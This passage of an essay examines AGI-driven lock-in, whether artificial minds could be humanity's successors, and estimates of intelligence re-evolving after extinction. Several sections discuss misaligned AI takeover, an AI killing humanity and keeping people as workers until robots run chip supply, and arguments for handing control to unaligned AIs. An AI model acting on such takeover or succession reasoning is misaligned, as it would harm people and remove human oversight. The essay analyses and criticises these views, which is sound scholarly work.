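A singularity could make lock-in more likely by turning a small lead into a very large one. Suppose two rivals develop AI at the same pace, with one three months behind the other. If the capability of both doubles every year, the leader is always about 19 per cent ahead. If both follow the hyperbolic curve, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, the gap widens. The leader is four times as capable as its rival a month before the leader's curve reaches infinity, and about fourteen times as capable a week before.

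Real growth would reach a ceiling, though, and the rival would reach much the same ceiling about three months later. The leader would have only those months to stop the rival for good. It might not try, or it might not realise how far ahead it was until it was too late.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists several things that could happen after somebody builds AGI. One is "not much", in which bottlenecks slow further progress, competitors soon catch up, and existing governments cope with the change. Another is a takeover by misaligned AI. Power could also become concentrated without any obvious break. In an interview introduced by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the researcher Rose Hadshar describes a small group whose AI workforce is so capable that strikes, courts and public pressure no longer restrain the group. Elections would continue on paper, and people might not be able to say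 on which day the old order ended.

A single world order could also arise without a singularity. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of world wars, and that another catastrophe could create support for something stronger. To last for millions of years, such a world government would probably need AGI, but it could acquire AGI gradually, under rules that already existed.

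### What could still change in a locked-in order

An order can fix some features of a society and leave the rest open. Suppose a world constitution permanently bans private armies and secession, guarantees everyone an income, and does nothing else. People could still move into digital bodies, redesign their minds, discover new physics and settle the galaxy. Some of these changes would be as large as the arrival of farming or industry. The singularity would then be the last great political change, but other kinds of transition could still follow.

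The founders could bring the order closer to permanent by fixing more of it in advance. They could forbid new kinds of mind, close whole fields of research or set a maximum population for each star system. The machines that enforced the rules would then have fewer new situations to interpret, and so fewer opportunities to go wrong. But a civilisation that had given up research for stability might struggle to defend itself against a rival that had continued.

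## Whether artificial minds would count as successors to humanity

A permanent order could outlast the people who founded it. If machines kept enforcing a constitution for a million years after the last human died, something intelligent would still exist on Earth, but people could reasonably disagree about whether the machines were humanity's successors or had only outlived it. Hardly anyone would call rats humanity's successors just because they outlived it.

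Two questions are easy to confuse here. The factual one is whether any intelligence remains that could have a history of its own, including further transitions. The moral one is whether its existence makes human extinction less bad. If artificial minds killed humanity and survived, further transitions could still follow, but that wouldn't excuse the killing.

### What a successor might need

Machines that depend on human technicians can't succeed humanity, because they will stop working soon after the technicians are gone. A successor therefore has to be able to repair and replace itself. It also has to be intelligent, so rats that outlived humanity would not count. These two conditions are enough for the factual question of whether further transitions could follow. A civilisation of machines with no feelings could still discover new physics, split into rival powers and rebuild itself, so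 the singularity that produced it need not have been the final transition.

Three other conditions mostly concern the moral question. A successor might have to be conscious, so that its life can go well or badly for it. It might also have to inherit human culture or share human values. Sharing human values can't mean having the same values as people today, since our own descendants would probably fail that test, just as most modern Europeans don't share the values of a thirteenth-century crusader. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* for giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect, once people have aligned and tested them. The proposal is about who makes decisions, not about replacing people, but it suggests that a successor could revise its values the way we do without having the same values.

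| Condition | Uploaded human minds | Machines that outlive us peacefully | A machine that kills us |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts without human help | If it controls its own industry | Probably, after a gradual handover | Uncertain |
| Intelligent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conscious | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Inherits human culture | Yes | Probably | It may know the culture and discard it |
| Shares human values | At first | Depends on how people made it | Not the value of human life |

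Uploaded minds have the strongest claim to be humanity's successors. A copy that remembered a human childhood could carry on human life even if nobody had survived the copying. Critics often object that an upload would only be a copy of the person, so the original would still die. That matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to upload, but much less to succession, because children aren't the same people as their parents either. An upload's claim might weaken later, as it edited its memories and motives.

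An artificial mind that killed humanity would have the weakest claim to be its successor, but it would still meet the factual conditions for succession if it could maintain itself. It might know all of Shakespeare's plays without valuing any of them.

### Machines as descendants

Moravec bases succession on culture instead of genes. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observes that people already depend on a growing body of information outside their genes, in brains, libraries and computers. Every year, machines do more of the work of maintaining this information. Once they can handle "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement", culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without people. He describes humanity as "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but he doesn't regard this as oblivion. He also predicts that machine awareness will develop into consciousness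 comparable with ours, though he could not demonstrate this.

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) describes a gentler handover in which robots run industry and taxes on their companies pay everyone a pension from birth. Human voters keep control through laws built into the companies' software. Anyone who wants to become a machine of unlimited power must give up their legal status as a human, accept a severance payment and leave Earth. People keep the planet, and the machines can expand in space.

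In this version, machines take over the leading role long before humanity disappears, if it ever does. Moravec partly acknowledges a weakness in this arrangement. Companies cut off in space would redesign themselves without human voters, and their built-in laws would matter less and less. People on Earth would then depend on the machines that still obeyed those laws to protect them. He expects former humans to stay decent, since a good reputation helps immortals do business, but he also thinks natural selection would slowly change the basic principles of all these beings. Later successors might therefore not share human values, even if the first ones did.

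Almost all of this is speculation. Moravec loosely compared the development of robots to the evolution of animals, and predicted that computing power would keep growing. His prediction of general-purpose robots in factories and some homes by 2010 was too early. He expected robots with human-level reasoning between 2030 and 2040.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who pioneered reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, thinks succession is inevitable. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that no authority can impose a single plan on humanity, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that AI or technologically augmented humans will succeed us.

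The conclusion concerns power, and having power over a species doesn't imply outliving it. Chickens outnumber people despite having far less power, though their situation is not encouraging. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said in a 2023 discussion with Sutton that history has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This is true at most of deliberate extermination, since humans hunted the moa and Steller's sea cow to extinction without intending to.

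Sutton also places AI in a cosmic history of four stages, in which dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life produces designed beings. People can have children without understanding how intelligence works, but he expects the designers of artificial minds to understand it, which would let them change those minds in new ways and at new speeds. This would be a further transition by any measure, and he doesn't suggest that it would be the last. But the contrast doesn't fit present AI very well, because engineers produce its abilities by training it on large amounts of data and only partly understand the result.

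Sutton thinks we can choose whether to regard such machines as our offspring, and that we could be proud of their achievements or horrified by them. Patel replied that kinship is little reason to welcome a successor, because the Nazis were human too, and nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, and said that any change should be voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with his first premise, because if nobody can stop the handover, people who object to it cannot refuse.

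Sutton's enthusiasm for AI doesn't follow from his argument. In *The future of AI*, he says that if AI is the universe's inevitable next step, people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But the death of the Sun is also inevitable, and that doesn't give people a reason to be proud of it.

### The case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction if it can create beings with much better lives. He assumes engineers will be able to give artificial minds every morally important trait, including consciousness and the capacity for love. He also assumes they could fairly easily leave out cruelty, irrational desires and the decline of old age, which evolution left in us because it selected for survival rather than well-being.

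Shiller also appeals to a moral principle. Most people agree that it's wrong to enrich ourselves when this harms future generations far more than it benefits us, even if our choices change who will be born. Shiller thinks anyone who accepts this should also accept that we ought to benefit future generations greatly when we would sacrifice comparatively little. Land, energy and materials are finite. If they could support artificial lives much better than ours, the generous choice would be to have artificial children.

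Shiller rules out force and suicide. He imagines that people would have no biological children, or that each generation would be much smaller than the last. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and the present population would take about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to fall to one person. The last people would have their artificial descendants for company. He claims that replacement would be the "good and decent thing" for the species to do, but not that everyone has a duty to take part.

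He considers three objections. The first is that some imperfections make life richer, and he replies that engineers could give artificial minds the most beneficial ones. The second is that medicine could perfect humans instead, and he replies that they would still need farmland and a lot of space. The third is that human beings add to the world's diversity, and he replies that artificial minds could be more diverse still, while a token human population lived in small communities. This last reply weakens his conclusion considerably, because a humanity that survives in small communities isn't extinct.

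Shiller's argument also depends on keeping the machines on Earth. Moravec would send them into space, where there is far more energy. Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that used the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the whole planet to people. Shiller could answer that even this small share would support many happy lives, but he would then be asking humanity to disappear for a tiny proportional gain.

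The assumption that vices could easily be avoided is also doubtful. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that training reveals little about a machine's later goals, nobody could make a successor kind and wise simply by choosing those traits. Shiller acknowledges that critics can treat his argument as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.

The philosopher John Danaher gives a different reason to make successors in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. He argues that artificial offspring could make the lives of people today more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after our deaths. For example, a composer may care whether anyone will hear her music in three hundred years. This is a reason to create successors but not to replace ourselves, because biological descendants could also listen to the music.

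### A future with nobody to benefit

Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) of a technologically advanced society with no conscious beings, which he called "a Disneyland without children". Its machines might trade, build and make discoveries faster than any human civilisation, but nobody would enjoy the results. The machines would still meet the factual conditions for a successor. Their society could even go through several more transitions, though these wouldn't matter to anyone in it.

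There is no agreed test for consciousness, so we might not be able to tell such a society from a happy one. Shiller points out that people attribute experiences to other animals because they behave as we do and have similar brain processes. If engineers reproduced the functions of neurons and the resulting machine acted like a person, we would have some reason to think it had experiences like a person's. He concedes that it is very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know. The argument is strongest for uploads, which copy a brain, and weaker for machines that learned to imitate human speech in some other way.

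Consciousness may not be enough to make an AI a successor to humanity. In a 2018 essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked when an AI that doesn't try to do what people want would still have moral value. Optimists compare such an AI to a child who grows up and makes its own choices, but Christiano thought comparing it to a company was just as accurate. He imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit, and doubted that we should be glad if it succeeded.

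He therefore distinguished a being whose welfare matters from a good successor, which is a being we should be happy to see get what it wants. A sadist's pain matters morally, but that is no reason to put him in charge. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* compares this distinction with how people think about animals. Many people think a cow deserves consideration because it can suffer, but few would let it decide the future of the galaxy.

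Christiano used a thought experiment, which he called implausible, to test whether artificial minds could be good successors to humanity. In it, engineers simulate the evolution of life on Earth until a civilisation slightly less mature than ours appears, then show it the real world and hand over control. Its members would not have our goals, but they would have evolved, raised families and argued about ethics. He thought that some such civilisations might be good successors, and that people could use the simulation to test whether a civilisation was willing to treat others generously. He still preferred an AI aligned with human wishes, which would let people decide about succession later.

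Defenders of unaligned AI think this comparison with companies or paperclip makers can be misleading. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people who expect such machines to create very little value are often picturing the stereotypical paperclip maximizer. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, the researcher Matthew Barnett says unaligned AIs would probably be conscious and would largely share our social and moral concepts, because they would have learned from human data. He would give them some control of the future, as he would human children.

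Learning from human data makes a completely alien mind less likely. But a machine could understand a human concept without caring about it, just as a torturer needs to understand pain as well as a doctor does. Barnett's argument is therefore stronger evidence that machines would inherit human culture than that they would share human values.

### The objections of Torres and Kulveit

Torres distinguishes equivalence views, which hold that only the process of dying out is bad, from further-loss views, which also count what is lost afterwards. A third group, pro-extinctionists, hold that it would be better if humanity no longer existed. If an AI killed everyone and then built a flourishing civilisation, that civilisation would not reduce the harm on an equivalence view. On a further-loss view, it might replace some of what was lost, but it would not undo the deaths.

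In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres calls many people in Silicon Valley pro-extinctionists even though they say they want to prevent human extinction, because their definition of humanity includes digital descendants. Torres (2025) opens *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* with the investor Peter Thiel hesitating when an interviewer asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel then said yes, with qualifications.

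The charge is fair against Shiller, who openly recommends extinction. It fits Moravec's retirement plan less well, because that plan reserves the Earth for people. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru use a related label, TESCREAL, for a group of Silicon Valley ideologies, but Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label explains anything about the people it covers. Someone who hopes digital minds will exist one day may also hope humans will live alongside them.

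Torres's sympathy with equivalence views also limits the objection to Shiller. On an equivalence view, there would be little wrong with humanity dying out over a thousand years if this really involved no force, deception or distress. The strongest objection would be that extinction is unlikely to happen that way.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, makes much the same complaint about legitimacy in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He uses "successionism" for the view that AI should replace humanity, or that this would be heroic or inevitable. He argues that the view spreads because it relieves a painful tension for people who build AI, who know the arguments that it could destroy humanity but want to see themselves as good. Believing that the machines are humanity's worthy children lets them see themselves as heroes.

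Kulveit recognises that this explanation doesn't show that successionism is false. One could explain the opposite belief in a similar way, since people have obvious motives for thinking that the universe would be worse without them. His direct objections are in an appendix. He argues there that people are far from the limits of their own wisdom, individually and collectively, so they should improve themselves before deciding whether to hand over to successors. He adds that they understand consciousness and value too poorly to risk destroying something irreplaceable, and that most people want their children to inherit the world, so any replacement of humanity would probably happen by force or trickery.

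Kulveit also accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then relying on the bolder claim that the forms likely to happen by default would be good. Shiller's conditions and Christiano's thought experiment support only the modest claim.

Defenders can accept much of this. Shiller and Sutton both say that nobody should impose the change. A commenter on *Alignment and Succession* defends a successionism that doesn't maximise any single quantity such as intelligence. The commenter compares it to replacing some forests with a more wonderful kind while keeping others, because variety is valuable. Applied to people, that reasoning favours adding artificial minds more than removing every human. The main remaining disagreement is about timing. Kulveit wants a wiser humanity to make the decision, while Sutton doesn't think humanity as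 a whole can make one.

### Whether the machine would keep running

Consciousness and values would hardly matter to the factual question if the machines soon broke down. Moravec's peaceful robots could take over industry while people were still around to fix mistakes, whereas an AI that killed everyone would lose all human help at once.

Today artificial minds couldn't last long without people to keep their power running. Coal power stations need regular deliveries of fuel, and nuclear reactors would shut themselves down when faults went unrepaired or the grid failed. Solar panels can work for decades, but the electronics that connect them to the grid usually need replacing sooner.

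Computers would wear out as well. Suppose that 9 per cent of an AI's chips failed each year and it couldn't make more. Half would be gone after a little over seven years, and fewer than 1 per cent would be left after fifty. A large stock of chips could keep the AI running for decades, but not forever. If it started with a million chips and needed only a thousand, it could continue for about 73 years.

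Making new chips is much harder than running old ones. The most advanced factories use machines with more than 100,000 parts, which come from hundreds of suppliers in many countries. The factories also need extremely pure chemicals, and the suppliers need mines, ships and factories of their own. Robots that could do 99 per cent of this work would still have to stop when they ran out of whatever the last 1 per cent provided. The AI might manage with older, simpler chips, but even those require a whole industry.

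An AI that planned ahead would have a strong reason to keep some people alive as workers, or to wait until robots could run the industry it depends on before killing everyone. The third feedback loop that Davidson and colleagues describe, in which robots build and run chip factories and do the mining, would remove the dependence on human workers. After that, nothing in physics would prevent the machines from lasting as long as they had energy and materials. But an AI might miscalculate, kill people as a side effect of something else, or carry out the orders of a human group that wanted everyone dead. Humanity could then disappear years before its would-be successor was able to survive without people.

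Moravec imagines a small "seed" colony that lands on an asteroid and grows into a facility of almost any size, but nobody has tested this, and no existing factory can reproduce itself without people. How long an AI would survive after destroying humanity is therefore speculative and would depend mainly on when it acted.

### What would be left of the biosphere

A machine that killed people with an engineered disease and then broke down might do little direct harm to other species. Abandoned nuclear reactors could contaminate their surroundings, but wolves and wild horses now live around Chernobyl. Farms and cities would stop expanding, so many ecosystems would probably recover, and evolution could continue.

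A machine that kept growing on Earth would be much more dangerous to other life. Humanity uses about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts, while the planet absorbs about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight, or 6,000 times as much. An industry that doubled its energy use every month would close this gap in just over a year. If the energy came from nuclear fusion, the Earth would then have to radiate twice as much heat as it does now. By the simplest calculation, its average surface temperature would rise from about 15 °C to about 70 °C, and extra water vapour would make it hotter still. Hardly any animal or plant could survive that. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, but if they covered the land they would shade out most of the plants.

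Even a benevolent civilisation might remove other animals. Shiller suggests in a footnote that the case for replacing humans applies about equally well to all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much and artificial creatures could have better lives. In Moravec's scenario, machines grow mostly in space and leave the Earth as a garden, but only because human voters keep them out. Without people, no one would enforce that restriction unless the machines wanted to preserve the planet.

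If the machines left the biosphere alone, another intelligent species might evolve, but it would share the solar system with a much older and more powerful civilisation. The machines could help it, ignore it or destroy it as soon as it began to make tools. A biological successor would have more freedom if the machines had broken down early. The worst outcome for later intelligence on Earth would be if the machines lasted just long enough to overheat the planet and then failed. That would leave no artificial successor and perhaps only microbes from which a biological one could evolve.

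## Calculations of the chance that intelligence evolves again

If humanity died out and its machines stopped working, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth. Researchers estimate the chance from how long the main steps toward intelligence took the first time and how long Earth will stay habitable, because they can't rerun evolution to see how often intelligence appears.

### What our own existence can tell us

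Our existence is compatible with intelligence being either common or extremely rare, because nobody exists to notice on the planets where it never evolved. This is an observer selection effect. Suppose two galaxies have a million Earth-like planets each, and intelligence evolves on half of the planets in one galaxy and on a single planet in the other. Everybody in either galaxy would find that intelligence had evolved on the one planet whose history they knew.

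In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter used the effect to explain why evolution took roughly as long to produce humans as the Sun lasts. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets out his reasoning. Humans appeared when Earth was nearly 5 billion years old, and the Sun burns hydrogen for about 10 billion years. There is no obvious reason for these times to be similar, since mutation and nuclear fusion are unrelated. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should have appeared when Earth was young, so Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer. On this view, as *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* explains, most biospheres expire before intelligence emerges, and it evolves in time on only a few planets, typically quite late.

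The selection effect applies only to the past. Any species that asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved at least once, but nothing guarantees that it will evolve there again.

### The hard-steps formula

Carter proposed that the path to intelligence included a few hard steps, each so improbable that it would take longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) illustrates this with dice. Two sixes in a row are likely in hundreds of throws, but the chance of getting them in a dozen is only about 24 per cent.

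Suppose that n hard steps must occur in order within a time T. Each step has a low rate λ, the chance per unit of time that it occurs once it is possible, so its average waiting time is 1/λ. The chance that a step occurs in a given short interval is λ times the length of that interval. If we choose one short interval for each step, the chance that every step occurs in its own interval is the product of these small chances. Adding up all possible choices of interval gives the product of the rates multiplied by T<sup>n</sup>. But this total includes every order in which the steps could occur, and there are n! orders, only one of which is allowed. The chance of finishing is therefore

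P ≈ λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>…λ<sub>n</sub> × T<sup>n</sup>/n!

The formula is approximate because it leaves out the small chance that a step has happened before its chosen interval. The table shows that this makes little difference when Earth has a billion habitable years left and each step takes 10 billion years on average.

| Hard steps needed | Formula | Exact chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5% |
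| 2 | 0.5% | 0.47% |
| 3 | 0.017% | 0.015% |

Evolution is much less than half as likely to complete two hard steps, each improbable in the time available, as it is to complete one. Extra time helps more when there are more steps, since doubling the time doubles the chance of completing one step but roughly quadruples the chance of completing two.

The same mathematics also describes cancer, which can require several rare mutations in one line of cells. Researchers introduced it for that purpose in 1953, according to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). The chance of cancer rises as a power of age, and the exponent can indicate how many mutations are needed. This confirms that the formula can work in biology, but not that intelligence evolved through hard steps.

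On the rare planets where all n hard steps succeed, their dates behave like n points scattered at random along a line. The points divide the line into n + 1 segments of equal average length, so the steps are evenly spaced on average, and the gap between the last step and the end of habitability has the same average length. This spacing doesn't depend on how hard the steps are, so we can't tell from a hard step's date how improbable it was. For example, if four hard steps occurred in a window of 5 billion years, a step that takes 20 billion years on average and one that takes 20 trillion would both seem to have taken about a billion.

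### What extinction would undo

Human extinction would leave other life on Earth. Mills and colleagues list the five most popular candidates for hard steps: life itself, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. How many of these would have to happen again depends on what survived.

The easy steps between the hard ones also take time. Roughly 600 million years separated the first animals from humans. In the table, each hard step takes 10 billion years on average, Earth has a billion habitable years left, and the easy steps take as long as they did before.

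| Most complex survivors | Hard steps to repeat | Time used by easy steps | Chance of new intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apes | Intelligence | About 7 million years | 10% |
| Small mammals | Intelligence | About 70 million years | 9% |
| Simple animals | Intelligence | About 600 million years | 4% |
| Single cells with a nucleus | Animals, intelligence | About 600 million years | 0.08% |
| Bacteria | Cells with a nucleus, animals, intelligence | About 600 million years | 0.001% |

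A disease that killed only people would leave the apes alive, whereas a machine that overheated the planet might leave little more than bacteria. The chance that intelligence evolves again differs by a factor of about ten thousand between these two cases, so how humans go extinct could matter more than anything else in the calculation.

The 10-billion-year average is only an illustration, and some of the 600 million years may have been spent waiting for intelligence to evolve rather than on easy steps. Surviving apes might also have a better chance per million years than a worm's distant descendants, depending on how much of human intelligence other animals already have. But if the last step is hard, its average waiting time is at least as long as Earth's habitable period, or about 5.5 billion years. The chance of it happening again in the next billion years would then be at most about 17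 per cent.

### How long Earth stays habitable

The Sun gets brighter as it ages, which warms the Earth. A warmer Earth has more rain and faster chemical weathering, in which carbon dioxide dissolved in rainwater reacts with rock and eventually ends up buried on the seabed. Weathering cools the planet by removing carbon dioxide, but plants need that gas. Land plants, and the animals that depend on them, will die out from either heat or a shortage of carbon dioxide.

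Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, trace how estimates of the biosphere's remaining lifetime have changed. In 1982 James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield gave it another 100 million years, because they thought plants would die once carbon dioxide fell to 150 parts per million. Ken Caldeira and James Kasting pointed out in 1992 that some plants, including maize and sugar cane, could survive at 10 parts per million, which extended the estimate to 900 million years. They calculated that heat alone would not end the biosphere for 1.5 billion years.

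Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024) revised both limits in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*. Their model lets maize-type plants survive down to 2.9 parts per million of carbon dioxide. They also raised the highest tolerable temperature from 50 °C to 65 °C, because a grass that grows near hot springs can stay healthy through weeks of such heat for ten hours a day if its roots host a fungus infected with a particular virus. Their longest estimate for the survival of land plants is another 1.86 billion years.

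Most of the disagreement about how long plants will survive comes from how strongly weathering responds to temperature. In older models, the weathering rate rises by a factor of about 2.7 for every 10 to 20 °C of warming, but recent evidence suggests that the same increase takes 30 to 40 °C. A weaker response removes less carbon dioxide, so plants eventually die of heat rather than a lack of carbon dioxide. When Graham and colleagues keep Caldeira and Kasting's weathering figures and change only the minimum carbon dioxide that plants need, plants last 1.3 billion years. With the weaker weathering response, they last about 1.8 billion years, whichever minimum is used.

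For intelligence to evolve again, Earth would need oxygen as well as plants. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, simulated about 400,000 versions of Earth starting 600 million years ago, kept the 4,787 that ended up resembling the present planet, and ran those forward. In these runs, oxygen drops abruptly as photosynthesis weakens, falling below 1 per cent of its present level about 1.08 billion years from now.

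| Study | What ends the period | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| Caldeira and Kasting | Too little carbon dioxide for plants | 0.9 billion |
| Ozaki and Reinhard | Oxygen below 1 per cent of today's level | 1.08 ± 0.14 billion |
| Graham and colleagues | Heat, if weathering responds weakly to temperature | 1.6 to 1.86 billion |
| Haqq-Misra and Wolf | Too little carbon dioxide, or heat | 1.35 to 1.87 billion |

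Haqq-Misra and Wolf used a three-dimensional climate model, which is a useful check because most earlier estimates relied on a few closely related simple models. Seafloor weathering could still shorten the longest estimates, but *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) finds that land life will still likely last at least another billion years.

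Intelligence probably has less time to evolve again than the longer figures suggest. In one of Graham and colleagues' main simulations, the average surface temperature passes 54 °C after 1.6 billion years. A desert shrub might survive that, but a large mammal probably could not, except perhaps near the poles. Graham and colleagues also held oxygen at its present level, so their result doesn't rule out an earlier collapse. Oxygen could become a problem well before it falls to 1 per cent, since Mills and colleagues put the minimum for long-term human settlement at 53 to 59 per cent of today's level. But Ozaki and Reinhard assumed that weathering responds fairly strongly to temperature, so oxygen might last longer than they estimated if Graham and colleagues are right that the response is weaker.

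A billion years is therefore a reasonable round figure for a species like ours. Even if all 1.86 billion years were usable, the chance in the example would rise only from about 10 per cent to 17 per cent for one hard step, and from about 0.5 per cent to 1.5 per cent for two.

A longer future also implies fewer hard steps in the past. The number of steps is roughly the time intelligence took to evolve divided by the time left. With 4.4 billion years behind us, 1 billion years ahead gives four or five steps, and 1.86 billion gives two or three. The time left is weak evidence, though, because it is a single interval and random intervals vary widely in length.

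### Estimating the rates from the fossil record

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate how improbable the steps were instead of assuming that they were hard. They considered up to four steps: the origin of life, cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction, and intelligence. They used a Bayesian method, starting with a range of possible waiting times and using the dates of the steps to update the probability of each waiting time.

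They started by assuming almost nothing about how long each step takes. Its average waiting time could be anywhere from the time a bacterium takes to divide to 10<sup>19</sup> years, with every factor of ten equally likely. To correct for observer selection, they divided the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all the steps would finish in time. The calculation almost guarantees that every step happens within 100 billion years if this correction is left out. Once it is included, the dates rule out very fast steps but fit extremely slow ones almost equally well.

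The table gives the probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1 per cent chance of producing intelligence while it is habitable.

| Steps included | Before using the dates | After using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% |
| Life, cells with a nucleus, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% |
| All four | 18% | 0.03% |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that these figures depend heavily on the starting range. Because a slow step fits the dates about as well as an extremely slow one, the assumed upper limit determines how much probability goes to the extreme cases. With three steps, the limit would have to be as low as about 40 billion years to leave even a 10 per cent probability that intelligence had more than a 10 per cent chance of evolving. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a limit that low unreasonable, given how little anyone knows about the steps.

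They also tested a version in which the last steps could not begin until oxygen was plentiful. This favoured faster rates, but rates that gave intelligence less than a one-in-a-trillion chance still had more than 60 per cent of the probability. In another version, they replaced Carter's treatment of our existence with the self-indication assumption, under which we should favour theories in proportion to the number of observers they predict. Our existence is then evidence that intelligence evolves easily. This reversed the result, but the assumption also favours almost any theory that predicts enough observers, however bizarre.

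The study covers the whole path from chemistry to intelligence, but only the last step might need repeating after human extinction. A rough calculation for that step has the same problem. Suppose its average waiting time is between a billion and 10<sup>19</sup> years, with every factor of ten equally likely. The chance that it happens in the next billion years is then about 3.5 per cent. Lowering the upper limit to a trillion years, without any new evidence about evolution, raises the chance to about 12 per cent.

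### Steps that may only look hard

Mills and colleagues, who study how life and the planet changed together, think there may have been no hard steps. The main evidence that a step was hard is that it seems to have happened only once, but they give two other explanations for this.

An evolutionary event can look unique because the evidence for other cases has disappeared. Plants and algae descend from a cell that captured a photosynthesising bacterium over a billion years ago, and this long seemed to have happened only once. Biologists then found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently done much the same thing, perhaps 100 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would almost certainly never have recognised them as a second case.

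The other explanation is that the first group to succeed prevents others from following. Early life may have eaten or outcompeted any later beginnings of life, then changed the atmosphere so that life could no longer start in the same way. Humans may similarly have driven other intelligent hominins to extinction. If so, our extinction would remove the obstacle, whereas in the hard-steps model it would not make the last step easier.

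Mills and colleagues suggest that people appeared so late because oxygen probably did not stay high enough for humans until about 400 million years ago, when 91 per cent of Earth's history had passed. Fire needs even more oxygen, about 88 per cent of the present level. On this view, intelligence took 400 million years to evolve once it became possible, rather than over four billion. If 400 million years were also the average waiting time, the chance of intelligence evolving again within a billion years would be about 92 per cent.

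That number is too optimistic to rely on, because it is based on a single success and isn't corrected for observer selection. A planet that became suitable 400 million years ago could still need a trillion years, on average, to produce intelligence. A lack of oxygen can explain why intelligence did not evolve earlier, but that doesn't show intelligence was likely to evolve once there was enough. Mills and colleagues claim only to have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have disproved it.

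Carter had already suggested in his 2007 paper that the rise of oxygen was itself a result of hard steps in evolution, such as the appearance of photosynthesising bacteria. Mills and colleagues reply that once such bacteria existed, the rise may have been only a matter of time, and that the appearance of the bacteria may not have been improbable either.

Robin Hanson replied to the reassessment in Overcoming Bias' *Life Without Hard Steps?*, arguing that three to nine hard steps still explain most of the facts reasonably well. He allows that there could be fewer if evolution spent part of the time waiting for suitable conditions. The two explanations are therefore compatible, since a lack of oxygen could have delayed some steps and luck others. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) focuses on the genetic code and symbolic language, which are close to the two steps Carter originally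 proposed. If language is the bottleneck, the survival of apes would raise the chance of intelligence evolving again by less than it seems, because language would still have to evolve again.

Observations of other planets could help settle the dispute. If astronomers find many Earth-like planets with plenty of oxygen, photosynthesis is probably not a hard step. These observations would reveal much less about the step from animals to intelligence, unless they also included signs of technology.

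### Intelligence from other planets

Another intelligence could also come from elsewhere in the universe. Hanson and his colleagues distinguish quiet civilisations, which stay small and leave little trace, from loud or "grabby" ones, which expand and visibly change the space they occupy. Their model is meant to explain why humanity appeared so early in the universe's history.

Small red stars can last a trillion years, about 200 times as long as Earth's habitable period. If their planets were as suitable as ours, life there would be about 40,000 times as likely to complete two hard steps. Most civilisations should then arise around red stars in the distant future. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that planets around such stars are probably bad places for complex life. Hanson and colleagues propose that loud civilisations will have filled the universe long before then, so a species like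 ours can only appear early.

Hanson estimates that it would take roughly a billion years for anyone from Earth to meet expanding aliens, which is close to the time Earth has left for complex life. If this is right, human extinction would not leave this part of the universe empty forever. The aliens could bring further transitions, but they would not descend from humanity or inherit its culture, except perhaps through any ruins they found. They might also arrive in time to prevent a new intelligent species from developing on Earth.

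The chance that intelligent aliens live nearby and the chance that intelligence evolves again on Earth depend on different steps. If cells with a nucleus are almost impossible to evolve but intelligence follows easily once there are animals, intelligent aliens would be extremely rare. Earth could still produce another intelligent species fairly soon, because it already has the cells. If intelligence is the only hard step, the galaxy may be full of animals, but neither intelligent aliens nor a second intelligent species on Earth would be likely. The absence of visible aliens is therefore weak evidence about whether intelligence would evolve again on Earth after our extinction.

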